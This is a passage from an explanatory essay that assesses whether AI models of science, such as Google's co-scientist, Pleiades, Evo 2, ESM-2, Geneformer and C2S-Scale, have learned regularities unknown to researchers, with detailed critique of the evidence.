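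He also limits the requirement for physical simulation to the physical sciences, so mathematics is only indirect evidence. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. The economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, one of Vafa's co-authors, called this a real conceptual advance because the AI had introduced some new, small-scale abstractions. But he said the AI had still combined ideas from the existing literature, and he did not consider the result a leap like Einstein's.

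### An unpublished result about bacteria

The best-known test with an unpublished discovery used Google's AI co-scientist, a group of AI agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. In early 2025 José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, gave it a question his laboratory had already answered in unpublished work.

The question concerned phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell containing its DNA and usually a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Some stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes spread by exploiting phages. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own shells but has to take its tails from phages. Penadés's group had noticed nearly identical cf-PICIs in different species of bacteria. This was puzzling because a phage's tail normally fits only a narrow range of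 hosts. The group's experiments showed that the shells can join with tails from phages that infect different species, and so deliver the DNA to new hosts.

The prompt, about a page long, contained some background, citations of earlier papers, and the question of how cf-PICIs had come to be in so many species. Two days later the system returned five ranked hypotheses. The top one, that the shells interact with the tails of a broad range of phages, matched the laboratory's finding. The others concerned how the DNA inserts itself into different genomes, other ways of entering a cell, the role of helper phages and the environment, and other routes of transfer, such as direct contact between bacteria.

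The full answer was not public, but much of it was. In 2023 Penadés's group had published a paper whose title stated that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature", and the system had that paper. It still had to infer that the tails could come from phages of other species. This was a fairly short step, because the tail largely determines which species a particle can infect, and the prompt included the fact that the elements occur in many species. Penadés told New Scientist that everything had already been published, but in different pieces, and that the system had put them together.

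That is still useful, and the short step had not been obvious to the specialists, who had spent years on the problem. But they also had to do the experiments, so those years don't show how hard the idea was to think of. It would be fairer to give microbiologists from other laboratories the same page and papers and ask them for five ranked hypotheses. If most of them ranked the tails first, the system's answer would show that it could read the literature competently, but the answer would be much more impressive if hardly any of them did.

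The prompt also contained the same kind of hint as Hla's. Penadés knew that the spread across species had an interesting explanation, and he presented it as the thing to explain. This was a single case, so it doesn't show how often the system would find the answer to other unpublished questions.

Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague have since collected enough unpublished results to estimate how often models can rediscover them. They asked other researchers for small findings that would each take a leading specialist about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results from September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later solved nearly 90% of the full set.

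Recall is unlikely to explain these scores, which show how quickly models are improving at research problems. But a physicist had already reached a definite answer to each problem, so the models did not have to decide what was worth investigating. They may also have solved many of the problems by applying known theory correctly, which can produce a new result without knowledge of any regularity that physicists had not stated.

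Success at rediscovery would show that a method can reach a result that was not stated in the material it was given, but not that a model had already learned such a result. The co-scientist spent two days generating and comparing hypotheses, and nothing suggests that the underlying model contained the answer about tails before it started. Similarly, if a model with a 1906 cutoff produced general relativity, we would have reason to expect the same method to make new discoveries with modern data, but we still wouldn't know whether a current model has already learned something that physicists have yet to notice. To find that out, researchers have to examine a current model and check what they find against the world.

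## A DNA fragment signal found inside an Alzheimer's blood-test model

In January 2026 two companies reported an attempt of this kind. Prima Mente, which builds AI models of brain disease, had one that could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, but its staff did not know what in the blood the model was using. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of neural networks, helped them investigate. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the team found a candidate signal inside the model, turned it into a simple rule and tested the rule on new people.

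### Loose DNA in the blood

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces enter the bloodstream. Biologists call these pieces cell-free DNA. Half of it disappears within about 15 to 30 minutes, so a blood sample reflects which cells have died recently. Most of the fragments come from white blood cells.

Nearly all of a person's cells have the same DNA sequence, so you can learn little from a fragment's sequence about the cell it came from. Cells also attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to some of the Cs in their DNA. These tags help control which genes are active. A brain cell and a white blood cell have different patterns of tags, so a fragment's methylation is more informative about its origin than its sequence.

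Fragment length is also informative, because DNA in a cell winds around spools of protein that protect it from the cutting enzymes. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 letters of DNA wrap around each spool and another protein holds about 20 more, which is why the most common fragment length is about 167. Much shorter fragments suggest that enzymes have cut into the wrapped part. According to *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), fragments with few methyl groups are generally shorter than fragments with many.

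### Pleiades and its classifier

Prima Mente's Pleiades is a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. It comes in three sizes, and Goodfire studied the largest, which has 7 billion parameters. Prima Mente trained it on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, where each token was a single letter or a methyl group. The model first learned to predict the next token, as a language model does, and then to reconstruct sequences. The training data are proprietary, according to *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades*, so outsiders cannot repeat the training.

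Prima Mente trained a classifier to detect Alzheimer's from Pleiades' internal activity. The blood samples came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The patients and healthy controls were well matched for age and sex. The classifier used only DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. It combined the fragments from each region into one summary, then combined those summaries into a prediction for each person. The samples contained over 30 billion fragments, but the classifier had only 81 diagnoses to learn from.

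The trade publication GEN reported an "89% success rate" for Pleiades on early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, rising to 97% when protein markers were added. It did not specify whether "success rate" meant accuracy, AUROC or something else.

### What the classifier was using

Goodfire first trained probes on the activity Pleiades produces for single fragments. The probes predicted a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but were worse at predicting which part of the genome it came from. These results showed what information was available to the classifier, but not which information it used.

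The researchers therefore trained a sparse autoencoder to split the same activity into separate features. They used gradient attribution, which estimates how much the classifier's output would change if a feature were slightly stronger. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier research had linked it to Alzheimer's.

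*Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for studying genomic models, includes an example unrelated to disease in which a sparse autoencoder found features that track length, so finding them here is not surprising in itself. The evidence connecting length to the Alzheimer's prediction comes from the attribution step. But a feature can correlate with length and still carry other information. Since fragments with few methyl groups tend to be shorter, some of the nine features could partly reflect methylation.

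A more direct check would be to remove the length information from the model's activity and measure how much worse the classifier performs. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*, an account written for potential customers, mentions removing the main signals to study weaker ones, but gives no numbers.

The researchers also looked at how Pleiades represents fragment length. When they reduced the model's activity to three dimensions, fragments of increasing length formed a smooth U-shaped curve, whose curvature changed at certain lengths, including 147 and 167. The team thinks the model may devote extra capacity to these lengths, which would suggest that they are especially informative for later tasks such as diagnosis. A simpler explanation for 167 is that it is the most common length in blood, so a model trained to predict DNA fragments would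 benefit from representing it well even if that length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's.

### A rule with eleven measurements

Goodfire then tried to distil the finding by replacing the complicated model with a simple one that people can read. The researchers chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than 147 letters, and calculated each in 354 regions of the genome. This gave 2,478 candidate measurements per person.

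They converted each measurement into a rank among the same person's regions. If a laboratory's equipment made all of someone's fragments look five letters longer, the ranking of the regions by median length would stay the same. The rule therefore tests whether fragments from certain regions are unusually short or long compared with those from the person's other regions, not whether people with Alzheimer's have shorter DNA fragments overall.

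With 2,478 measurements and 81 people, many measurements will differ between patients and controls by luck. If none of them had any connection with Alzheimer's, about 124 would still pass a test with a 5% false-positive rate. To find the more stable ones, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the 81 people, allowing repeats, and kept only measurements that the selection procedure chose in at least 90 of the samples. Eleven survived. The final rule was a logistic regression, which gives each measurement x a weight w and turns the total into a probability:

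probability of Alzheimer's = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₁x₁₁))

Here b is a constant. Measurements of very short fragments were over-represented among the eleven. All four cell types associated with the chosen regions contributed, including brain and immune cells.

Repeated sampling does not protect against a peculiarity of the 81 people, because every sample comes from the same group. Results on the training data can therefore be very misleading, as *The dangers of data double dipping in assessing the classification accuracies* shows with protein measurements. In that study, adding markers to a model kept raising its score on the data used to build it, while its score on separate data peaked and then fell.

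Goodfire tested on 25 people from a separate cohort, called OPTIMA. For comparison, the researchers used the same selection procedure to build classifiers from methylation and from estimates of which cell types the fragments came from.

| Measurements used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
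| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The distillation lets people state the signal and check it. Another laboratory with the list of measurements and weights could apply the rule to its own blood samples without access to Pleiades.

It is less clear that the rule describes what Pleiades does. In distillation, the simple model is usually trained to reproduce the complicated one's outputs. Goodfire's researchers instead trained their rule on the patients' diagnoses and used Pleiades only to decide what kind of measurement to try. The rule and the Pleiades classifier could have similar scores and still be right about different people. Comparing their predictions person by person would show how closely they agree.

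### What 25 people can show

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the rule probably does better than guessing on people like those in OPTIMA, but its true AUROC could be anywhere from barely useful to excellent.

The evidence that length works better than methylation is weaker. Their scores differ by 0.23, and their intervals overlap between 0.56 and 0.79, though this overlap does not by itself rule out a real difference. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the published intervals would imply a 95% range for the difference of roughly −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. The errors are probably not independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, and this could make the range narrower. Goodfire could calculate the range properly by resampling the 25 people and comparing the two classifiers in each resample.

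Combining all the measurements raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84, but that improvement is too small to interpret in a sample of 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, moving one of those 12 from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08, more than the whole improvement.

Methylation may still be informative despite these results. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* compared the cell-free DNA of 35 patients and 35 controls and found 102 positions where methylation was associated with the disease. Goodfire's methylation classifier used simple summaries of each region, such as the average, so it may have missed differences at single positions. The earlier associations might also not hold in a new group of patients.

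### Disease or blood handling

Even a precise AUROC of 0.78 would not show why fragment length predicts the diagnosis. Goodfire acknowledges that length might be predictive "because it tracks real pathology, or because it correlates with confounders". It also lists the small sample, the narrow range of people and the wide intervals as limitations, and describes the work as an early proof of concept.

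Blood handling is an obvious possible confound. Liu and colleagues report that the type of collection tube and the delay before processing can both change the measured fragment lengths. If blood sits too long in one common type of tube, white blood cells release more DNA into it. Eating also shifted the lengths in one study of healthy people, where the share of short fragments rose and the share of long ones fell half an hour after a meal, with the opposite trend after two hours. If a clinic saw its patients after lunch and its healthy volunteers before breakfast, a classifier could learn to separate the two groups by whether they had recently eaten rather than by disease.

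Goodfire used ranks, which remove a shift that affects all regions equally. They may not remove the effect of extra DNA from white blood cells. Prima Mente chose regions where cell types differ, so the extra DNA could change some regions more than others.

Testing on a second cohort helps with some confounds but not all. The OPTIMA group differed from the first in age and method of diagnosis, and possibly in how laboratories collected and sequenced the blood. Such differences would usually make the rule less accurate, so its success is encouraging. But if both studies handled patients' blood differently from controls' blood, and the difference was similar in each, the rule could succeed in both without detecting anything about Alzheimer's.

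Goodfire also tested its final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51 (0.41–0.62). The researchers think the signal may therefore be specific to Alzheimer's rather than reflect brain disease in general. But the same result would also be expected if the classifier relied on some quirk of how the Alzheimer's studies collected blood, and the Parkinson's dataset lacked that quirk. A better comparison would use blood from Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients collected at the same clinics and handled the same way.

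Alternatively, the signal could be biological but not specific to Alzheimer's. In *Fragmentation signatures in cancer patients resemble those of patients with vascular or autoimmune diseases*, Curtis, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied blood from 882 people and found fragment patterns like those of advanced cancer in people with blood clots, lupus or other autoimmune diseases but no cancer. The patterns correlated with proteins that indicate inflammation. A test trained only on cancer patients and healthy people would therefore be likely to produce false alarms in people with these other diseases. An Alzheimer's classifier trained only on patients and healthy controls could have the same problem.

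The locations of the eleven measurements are also inconclusive. Some of the regions are near genes with known or plausible links to Alzheimer's, but Prima Mente had already restricted the analysis to regions relevant to the disease, so a random selection would probably include some near such genes too. Repeatedly drawing random sets from the 354 regions would show how many to expect by chance.

### How new the finding is

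Researchers have used fragment length to study cancer for over 25 years, as Curtis and colleagues note, so only the connection with Alzheimer's could be new. Goodfire writes that nobody had explored that connection systematically, but an earlier exploratory study, described by Liu and colleagues, found that Alzheimer's patients had lower concentrations of fragments around 166 and 500 letters long than healthy older people, although their total amounts of cell-free DNA were similar. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*, an August 2025 review, also mentions differences in fragmentation and suggests using them for diagnosis.

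Someone had therefore stated a rough version of the pattern before Goodfire looked inside Pleiades. The more specific rule, about relative lengths in particular regions, appears to be new. Goodfire claims only that the method helps researchers choose which of many hypotheses to test first. A team that had read the exploratory study might have tried fragment length anyway, but Goodfire's team gave it priority because of what they saw inside Pleiades.

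The closest independent evidence comes from Johns Hopkins University. A dataset description, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, reports that fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in an analysis of 645 people, but gives no AUROC. It seems to describe an earlier version of the study in *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases* (Annapragada, Foda and colleagues, 2026), since the two have almost identical discovery and validation groups. The published abstract reports a working classifier only for liver disease. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Based Liquid Biopsy May Detect Liver Fibrosis, Cirrhosis and Chronic Disease Signals* (2026) says the team found signals associated with neurodegenerative conditions but had too few cases to build a classifier for them. These findings support the idea that such diseases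 affect fragmentation, but the team did not test Goodfire's eleven measurements.

### A study that would decide it

A decisive study would fix the eleven measurements and their weights in advance, then apply them to new people at several clinics. With 200 patients and 200 controls, a true AUROC of 0.78 would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.83. The clinics would need to use the same tubes and processing times for everyone, record when people last ate, and mix patients' and controls' samples in each laboratory batch. Brain scans or spinal fluid tests should confirm the diagnoses. The controls should include people with other dementias and with inflammatory diseases, because doctors also need to distinguish Alzheimer's from these conditions.

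Blood taken before anyone fell ill would be especially useful, since staff could not have treated future patients' samples differently. LabMedica's *Blood Test for Early Alzheimer's Detection Could Help Slow Disease Progression* describes a collection of 775 samples, gathered over up to 12 years, that researchers at Brigham Young University plan to use to validate a methylation test. Storage can alter DNA, so the samples would need to have been stored for similar lengths of time.

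If the rule passed, fragment length would be a real marker of Alzheimer's, whatever the biological reason. Finding the reason would take laboratory work, such as testing whether the disease changes the enzymes that cut DNA or the cells that die. If the rule failed, Pleiades might still have learned a real pattern that the eleven measurements describe badly, so the study should also run the full classifier on the same samples.

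A clinically useful test would also have to add something to existing ones. By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared four blood tests for signs of Alzheimer's, according to National Geographic's *What Alzheimer’s Blood Tests Can’t Tell You About Your Dementia Risk* (2026). A marker that doesn't improve on these could still be a discovery about the disease.

Goodfire wrote in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way, and it promises a publication in its account for customers. No results appear to have come out by early December 2026. The abstract of a later paper on Pleiades, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions tasks involving cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's. GEN reports that Pleiades is also part of SANDBOX, a study at 15 British sites. That study could provide the new patients needed to test the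 fragment-length rule.

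## What models of genomes and cells have learned

The signal that Goodfire found using Pleiades was one candidate from one model. Other models of DNA, proteins and cells contain thousands of internal features that might correspond to something biologists have not noticed. Biology suits this kind of search because most of these models learn from sequences and measurements, so they cannot be repeating a written explanation. When nobody knows the right answer, researchers can often find it in the laboratory, for example by making a mutation and measuring its effect.

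### Harmful mutations in a breast cancer gene

Evo 2 is a foundation model of DNA from the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, and its partners. Like Pleiades, it learned by predicting what comes next in a DNA sequence. It trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Nature, March 2026).

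In the preprint, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe how they used it to judge mutations without any further training:

score = log p(sequence with the mutation) − log p(normal sequence)

A very negative score means Evo 2 assigns the mutated sequence a much lower probability than the original. A mutation that makes the sequence 100 times less probable scores about −4.6 in natural logarithms.

The researchers compared these scores with laboratory measurements of 3,893 single-letter changes to BRCA1, a gene in which harmful mutations raise the risk of breast cancer. When they pooled changes inside and outside the protein-coding parts of the gene, Evo 2 identified those that disabled the gene better than any other model they tried. They also trained a small classifier on Evo 2's internal activity and some of the BRCA1 measurements, which reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the rest. Recall is unlikely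 to explain the original scores, because the only human genome in the training data was the standard reference sequence.

Evo 2's success may rest on a rule that biologists have long used to judge mutations. Harmful mutations tend to die out, so a DNA letter that stays the same across many species is probably important. Brixi and colleagues attribute the model's success to the variation between species in its training data, and another of their results fits this explanation. For safety reasons, they left viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes out of the training data, and Evo 2's scores did not correlate with the effects of mutations on proteins from human viruses. The model had evidently not learned a general chemistry of proteins that it could apply to unfamiliar families.

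The general rule has therefore been stated, but nobody has written down how it applies at every position in a genome. Measuring what Evo 2 adds requires comparing it with good conservation scores and specialised models. On insertions and deletions in ClinVar, a public database of human genetic variants, Evo 2 beat the alternatives, including a version of the conservation score PhyloP. On single-letter changes in protein-coding DNA, its two model sizes ranked fourth and fifth.

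A model can also score well partly because some types of mutation are usually more harmful than others, which geneticists already know. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* (2026) describes a study of farm animals in which Evo 2 classified variants with an AUROC of 0.921. This fell to 0.844 when the researchers compared only variants of the same type, so differences between types accounted for nearly a fifth of the model's advantage over guessing.

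### Features for exons and viral insertions

Brixi and colleagues worked with Goodfire to train a sparse autoencoder on Evo 2's activity to see what the model represents internally. For each known biological concept they chose, they searched for features that were more active in DNA containing examples of it.

Human genes consist of exons, most of which code for protein, separated by introns, which the cell cuts out. The team found separate features in Evo 2 for coding regions, introns, and the first and last letters of an exon, although the model was trained without labels for any of these. The features also mapped exons and introns in the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data, though mammoth genes closely resemble those of living mammals.

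Another feature responds to prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's chromosome. It is active on known prophages in *E. coli*, and on the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. The feature remained active when the researchers scrambled those stored pieces. They take this as evidence that Evo 2 associates that part of the genome with viruses and has not just memorised viral sequences. "Prophage" is therefore an incomplete name for the feature, since the scrambled pieces contain no viral sequence.

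The feature was also active in some regions that standard software had not marked as viral, and these regions contained genes typical of prophages. This is a modest example of a model's features going beyond the existing labels, but people could judge it only because they already knew what prophage genes look like.

### Grading a feature that has no name

The same search could not have found a feature for an unknown pattern, because it starts from a list of known concepts. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes validating many features by how well they align with "canonical biological concepts". Features that match no known concept are the most interesting candidates for new knowledge, but this method cannot validate them.

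Probes, too, can reveal only known mechanisms. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* uses them to infer a mutation's likely effects from Evo 2's activity, such as disrupting the place where a cell cuts out an intron. Goodfire acknowledges this limitation and suggests sparse autoencoders for finding unnamed mechanisms.

The list of known concepts is also short in some areas. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional patterns in the proteins of animals, plants and other eukaryotes had only about 350 entries in 2025. A feature could easily match a real pattern that nobody has catalogued yet.

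Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, show how large the unmatched part can be. They trained sparse autoencoders on the smallest version of ESM-2, a model that learned to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. They compared the features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database curated by experts, using this score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of a feature's active positions that have the label, and recall is normally the share of labelled positions where the feature is active. One feature is active at just two positions in a type of protein region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect but its recall was 0.011, so its F1, the harmonic mean of the two, was about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall as the share of labelled regions where the feature is active. The feature was active in every region,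 so its F1 rose to 1.

Even with this generous method, fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. The others could be unknown biology, but could also be fragments of known concepts or by-products of the autoencoder. When Simon and Zou shuffled ESM-2's parameters and repeated the procedure, no features matched the biological concepts. Hundreds still tracked particular amino acids, so a feature can follow a regular pattern even when the model has learned nothing.

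Some of the model's apparent errors were gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature marks an amino acid in the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label, and another database, InterPro, confirmed that the exception had the pattern too. A second feature identified missing labels for a family of protein-cutting enzymes, which had also already been recorded outside Swiss-Prot.

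A third feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium. For most of these enzymes, the database did not record the binding sites. Simon and Zou inferred the sites from one labelled protein and say the inference still needs validation. These cases also show a flaw in using F1 to test for new knowledge, since a correct detection missing from the database lowers the score as much as a mistake does.

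Some tests of a feature do not require it to match an existing label. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Over about 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72, and it was similar for features that matched Swiss-Prot annotations and those that did not. This is a fair test of whether a description captures a feature. However, Claude also received database information about the proteins, so its descriptions may favour familiar ideas. An accurate description also does not show that the pattern matters to a living cell.

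Changing a feature can show whether the model uses it. In the protein collagen, every third amino acid is glycine. When Simon and Zou strengthened certain features at one glycine, ESM-2 assigned a higher probability to glycine three places along. Strengthening features that simply detect glycine had no such effect.

Researchers can test whether a feature matters outside the model by comparing it with laboratory measurements. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that mutations damaged a protein more when they silenced features at more positions. That study used features with known meanings, but the method would also work for features whose meanings are unknown. If mutations that silence such a feature do more damage than conservation scores predict, the feature probably reflects something real that those scores don't capture.

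Few researchers have taken this step. Adams and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, treat useful features without a known function as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examines a model that predicts how much heat small antibodies can withstand. Some of the model's features marked parts of the antibodies already known to stabilise them, and others marked amino acids nobody had studied in this role. A laboratory could replace those amino acids and test whether the antibodies unfold at a lower temperature.

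### Strange proteins that were not new

Lindsey's *Phages, protein language models, and the art of not fooling yourself* describes an attempt with Goodfire to find new biology by looking for whatever is unusual to a model. About half the genes in phages have no known function. The team used larger versions of ESM-2 to search about 600 uncharacterised phage proteins for ones that were new to science.

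About 90 of the 600 proteins were far from every protein of known function in the model's internal representation. They formed 31 clusters, which initially suggested undiscovered families. The team then searched the full protein databases and found a near-identical match for 94% of the 600, typically with 98% of the amino acids in common, and no relative for 32.

Only seven of those 32 proteins were among the 90 that the model had flagged as unusual. If the two lists were unrelated, we would expect about five in common (600 × 90/600 × 32/600 = 4.8), so the model's flags were hardly better than chance at finding new sequences.

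Finally, the team predicted the shapes of the 32 and found no convincing new fold. Six resembled known folds, four were too short to form one, and 22 folded weakly or gave no confident structure. Lindsey thinks those 22 are probably chains without a fixed shape. This is plausible, but prediction programs also tend to do worse on proteins without relatives, so a new fold might also give a weak or uncertain prediction.

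Most of these proteins were therefore not new, but their functions mostly remain unknown. Of the matches, 82% were to entries labelled uncharacterised or hypothetical. Only about 10% gave a specific function, often because the protein came from a bacterium and the team's phage database did not include bacterial proteins.

A probe on the model's activity assigned broad roles to 61 of the 600 proteins of unknown function. On proteins of known function, it was right about nine times out of ten when it was this confident. That accuracy may not hold for the unknown proteins, which could differ from those that biologists have managed to study. Laboratory tests of the 61 would show whether it does, and whether the model can supply functions that are in no database.

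### The tree of life in Evo 2

In August 2025 Goodfire reported that Evo 2 had encoded the tree of life. The researchers sampled DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria and averaged Evo 2's activity for each species into a single list of numbers. They linked each species to the species with the closest lists and measured the distance between any two as the shortest path along the links. These distances correlated at 0.78 with those on a standard evolutionary tree. The researchers then trained a projection onto a few dimensions to reproduce the evolutionary distances, and the correlation rose to 0.98 on groups of species left out of the training.

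*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) describes a four-and-a-half-day attempt to repeat this. The correlations were only 0.38 and 0.50, and the second should have been inflated because it was measured on the same species used to train the projection. The replicators suspect that the correlations were low mainly because of their choice of species.

Even the higher correlations would not show that Evo 2 represents evolution itself. Related species have similar DNA, so any reasonable summary of their DNA will be similar too. Averaging over many regions prevents a letter-by-letter comparison, but it preserves overall statistics, such as how common the letters G and C are, which also tend to be similar in related species. A program that only counted short strings of letters would probably show some of the same pattern.

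Distances can also match well while the tree is wrong. Suppose that species A and B are each other's closest relatives, as are C and D, but B and D have evolved much faster. The distances might be:

| Pair | True distance | Model's distance |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 6 | 7 |
| C–D | 6 | 7 |
| A–C | 3 | 3 |
| B–D | 11 | 10 |
| A–D | 7 | 7 |
| B–C | 7 | 7 |

With four species, the correct pairing is the one whose two distances have the smallest sum. The true distances sum to 12 for A–B and C–D, and to 14 for each of the other two pairings. The model's distances sum to 14 for the correct pairing but 13 for A–C and B–D, so they produce the wrong tree even though their correlation with the true distances is 0.96.

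A better test would build a tree from the model's distances and compare its branches with those of the accepted tree. *Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* applies such a benchmark to protein models and finds that they consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees, although they are good at predicting missing amino acids. Evo 2, a DNA model, could do better.

Evo 2's match to the known tree may also come partly from labels in its training data. The replicators note that some of the later data had labels inserted at regular intervals giving each organism's place in the standard classification, so people had told the model part of the answer. Even without the labels, biologists already have a tree of bacteria. If Evo 2's tree differed from it at some branch and later evidence supported Evo 2's version, that would be much better evidence of an unstated regularity than a close match.

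### Genes that rise together

Other models take measurements of how active each gene is in each of millions of single cells, and learn to predict some of these measurements from the rest. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), Kendiukhov catalogued the features in two such models, Geneformer and scGPT.

For each of the 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT, Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes most associated with the feature were unusually common in any known biological process or network. About 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's had at least one match. These included features for cell division and DNA repair.

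These matches show that the models have learned which genes tend to be active together, but not which genes control which. Two genes may be active together because one switches on the other, or because a third switches on both. A model can predict ordinary cells well without distinguishing these possibilities, since the correlation is the same in both cases.

To separate them, Kendiukhov used an experiment in which biologists had suppressed individual genes. Forty-eight of these genes code for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on or off. If Geneformer represented this control, suppressing a transcription factor should have changed features associated with the genes it regulates. At least one feature changed for 92 of 100 suppressed genes of all kinds, but the changes matched the known targets for only three of the 48 transcription factors.

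The low number of successes might have been due to the autoencoder, which had been trained on a single type of cancer cell. When Kendiukhov trained another on more varied cells, the number rose from three to five. None of the original three was among the five, which suggests that some or all of these successes were luck. The result still doesn't prove that Geneformer has learned nothing about control, because the list of known targets is incomplete, and a feature that responded to a real but unrecorded target would have counted as a failure.

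Kendiukhov also looked for signs that the unmatched features were meaningful. At least 95% of them belonged to groups of features that were often active together and included some features with known meanings. But each layer of Geneformer had only 6 to 12 groups, which covered nearly all the layer's features, so almost any feature would have passed this test. Kendiukhov concludes that most of the unmatched features are probably not random noise, but that falls far short of showing that they have biological meaning.

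### Adding two effects together

Checking a model's predictions is a more direct test of whether it has learned how genes affect each other. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, Nature Methods, 2025) compared seven deep-learning models, including scGPT and Geneformer, with some very simple rules.

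One task used an experiment in which biologists had raised the activity of 100 genes one at a time, and of 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, then predicted the other half. The simple rule was:

predicted effect of A and B together = effect of A alone + effect of B alone

If raising the activity of gene A increases the log activity of a third gene by 0.5, and raising that of gene B increases it by 0.3, an additive rule predicts that raising both will increase it by 0.8. The rule uses no data from experiments that raised two genes together, yet every deep-learning model tested had a larger error.

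The stated rule here is that the effects of changing two genes add up, so an unstated regularity would have to be in the cases where changing both does more or less than the sum of their separate effects. The additive rule cannot predict these cases, but the deep-learning models were no better at finding them than a rule that assumed the changes had no effect.

The other main task was to predict the effect of changing a gene when the model had seen no experiments on that gene. No deep-learning model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that always predicted the average effect of the other changes. A linear model improved when it could learn from a separate set of experiments in which biologists had changed genes. This agrees with Kendiukhov's suggestion that models need such data to learn cause and effect. The Arc Institute has since built a model called State that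 trains on large collections of these experiments, so the 2025 comparison does not show how well newer models would do.

### One drug from a list of thousands

In October 2025 Google and Yale University announced that C2S-Scale, a language model with 27 billion parameters, had made a new prediction about cancer treatment and that laboratory tests had confirmed it. The model works with cells written as text. *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset* (2026) explains the method behind it, Cell2Sentence, which represents a cell as a "cell sentence", a list of gene names ordered from the most active to the least. A simple formula can recover approximate activity levels from the ranking.

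The researchers wanted drugs that would make tumours more visible to the immune system. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface, which lets immune cells recognise abnormal cells, but some tumours display too few fragments. A molecule called interferon makes cells display more. The team sought a drug that would strengthen this effect where a little interferon was already present, but do almost nothing without it.

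They simulated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs in both situations. One that stood out was silmitasertib, which blocks the enzyme CK2. In laboratory tests on a human cell type that was not in the training data, silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display, and a low dose of interferon had a modest effect. Together they increased it by about 50%. According to the announcement, nobody had previously reported this effect of silmitasertib.

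The prediction was specific, since it included both the condition under which the drug would work and the condition under which it would fail. However, the collaboration ran the tests itself, so they are not an independent replication, and an effect in cultured cells may not help patients.

It is also unclear how much of the prediction came from the cell data. C2S-Scale started as a general language model trained on text, and scientists already knew that CK2 influences the immune system. Unlike Evo 2, it could therefore have combined published facts, as Google's AI co-scientist did with phage tails. Between 10% and 30% of the drugs it highlighted had known links to the effect, which could reflect either good predictions or recall.

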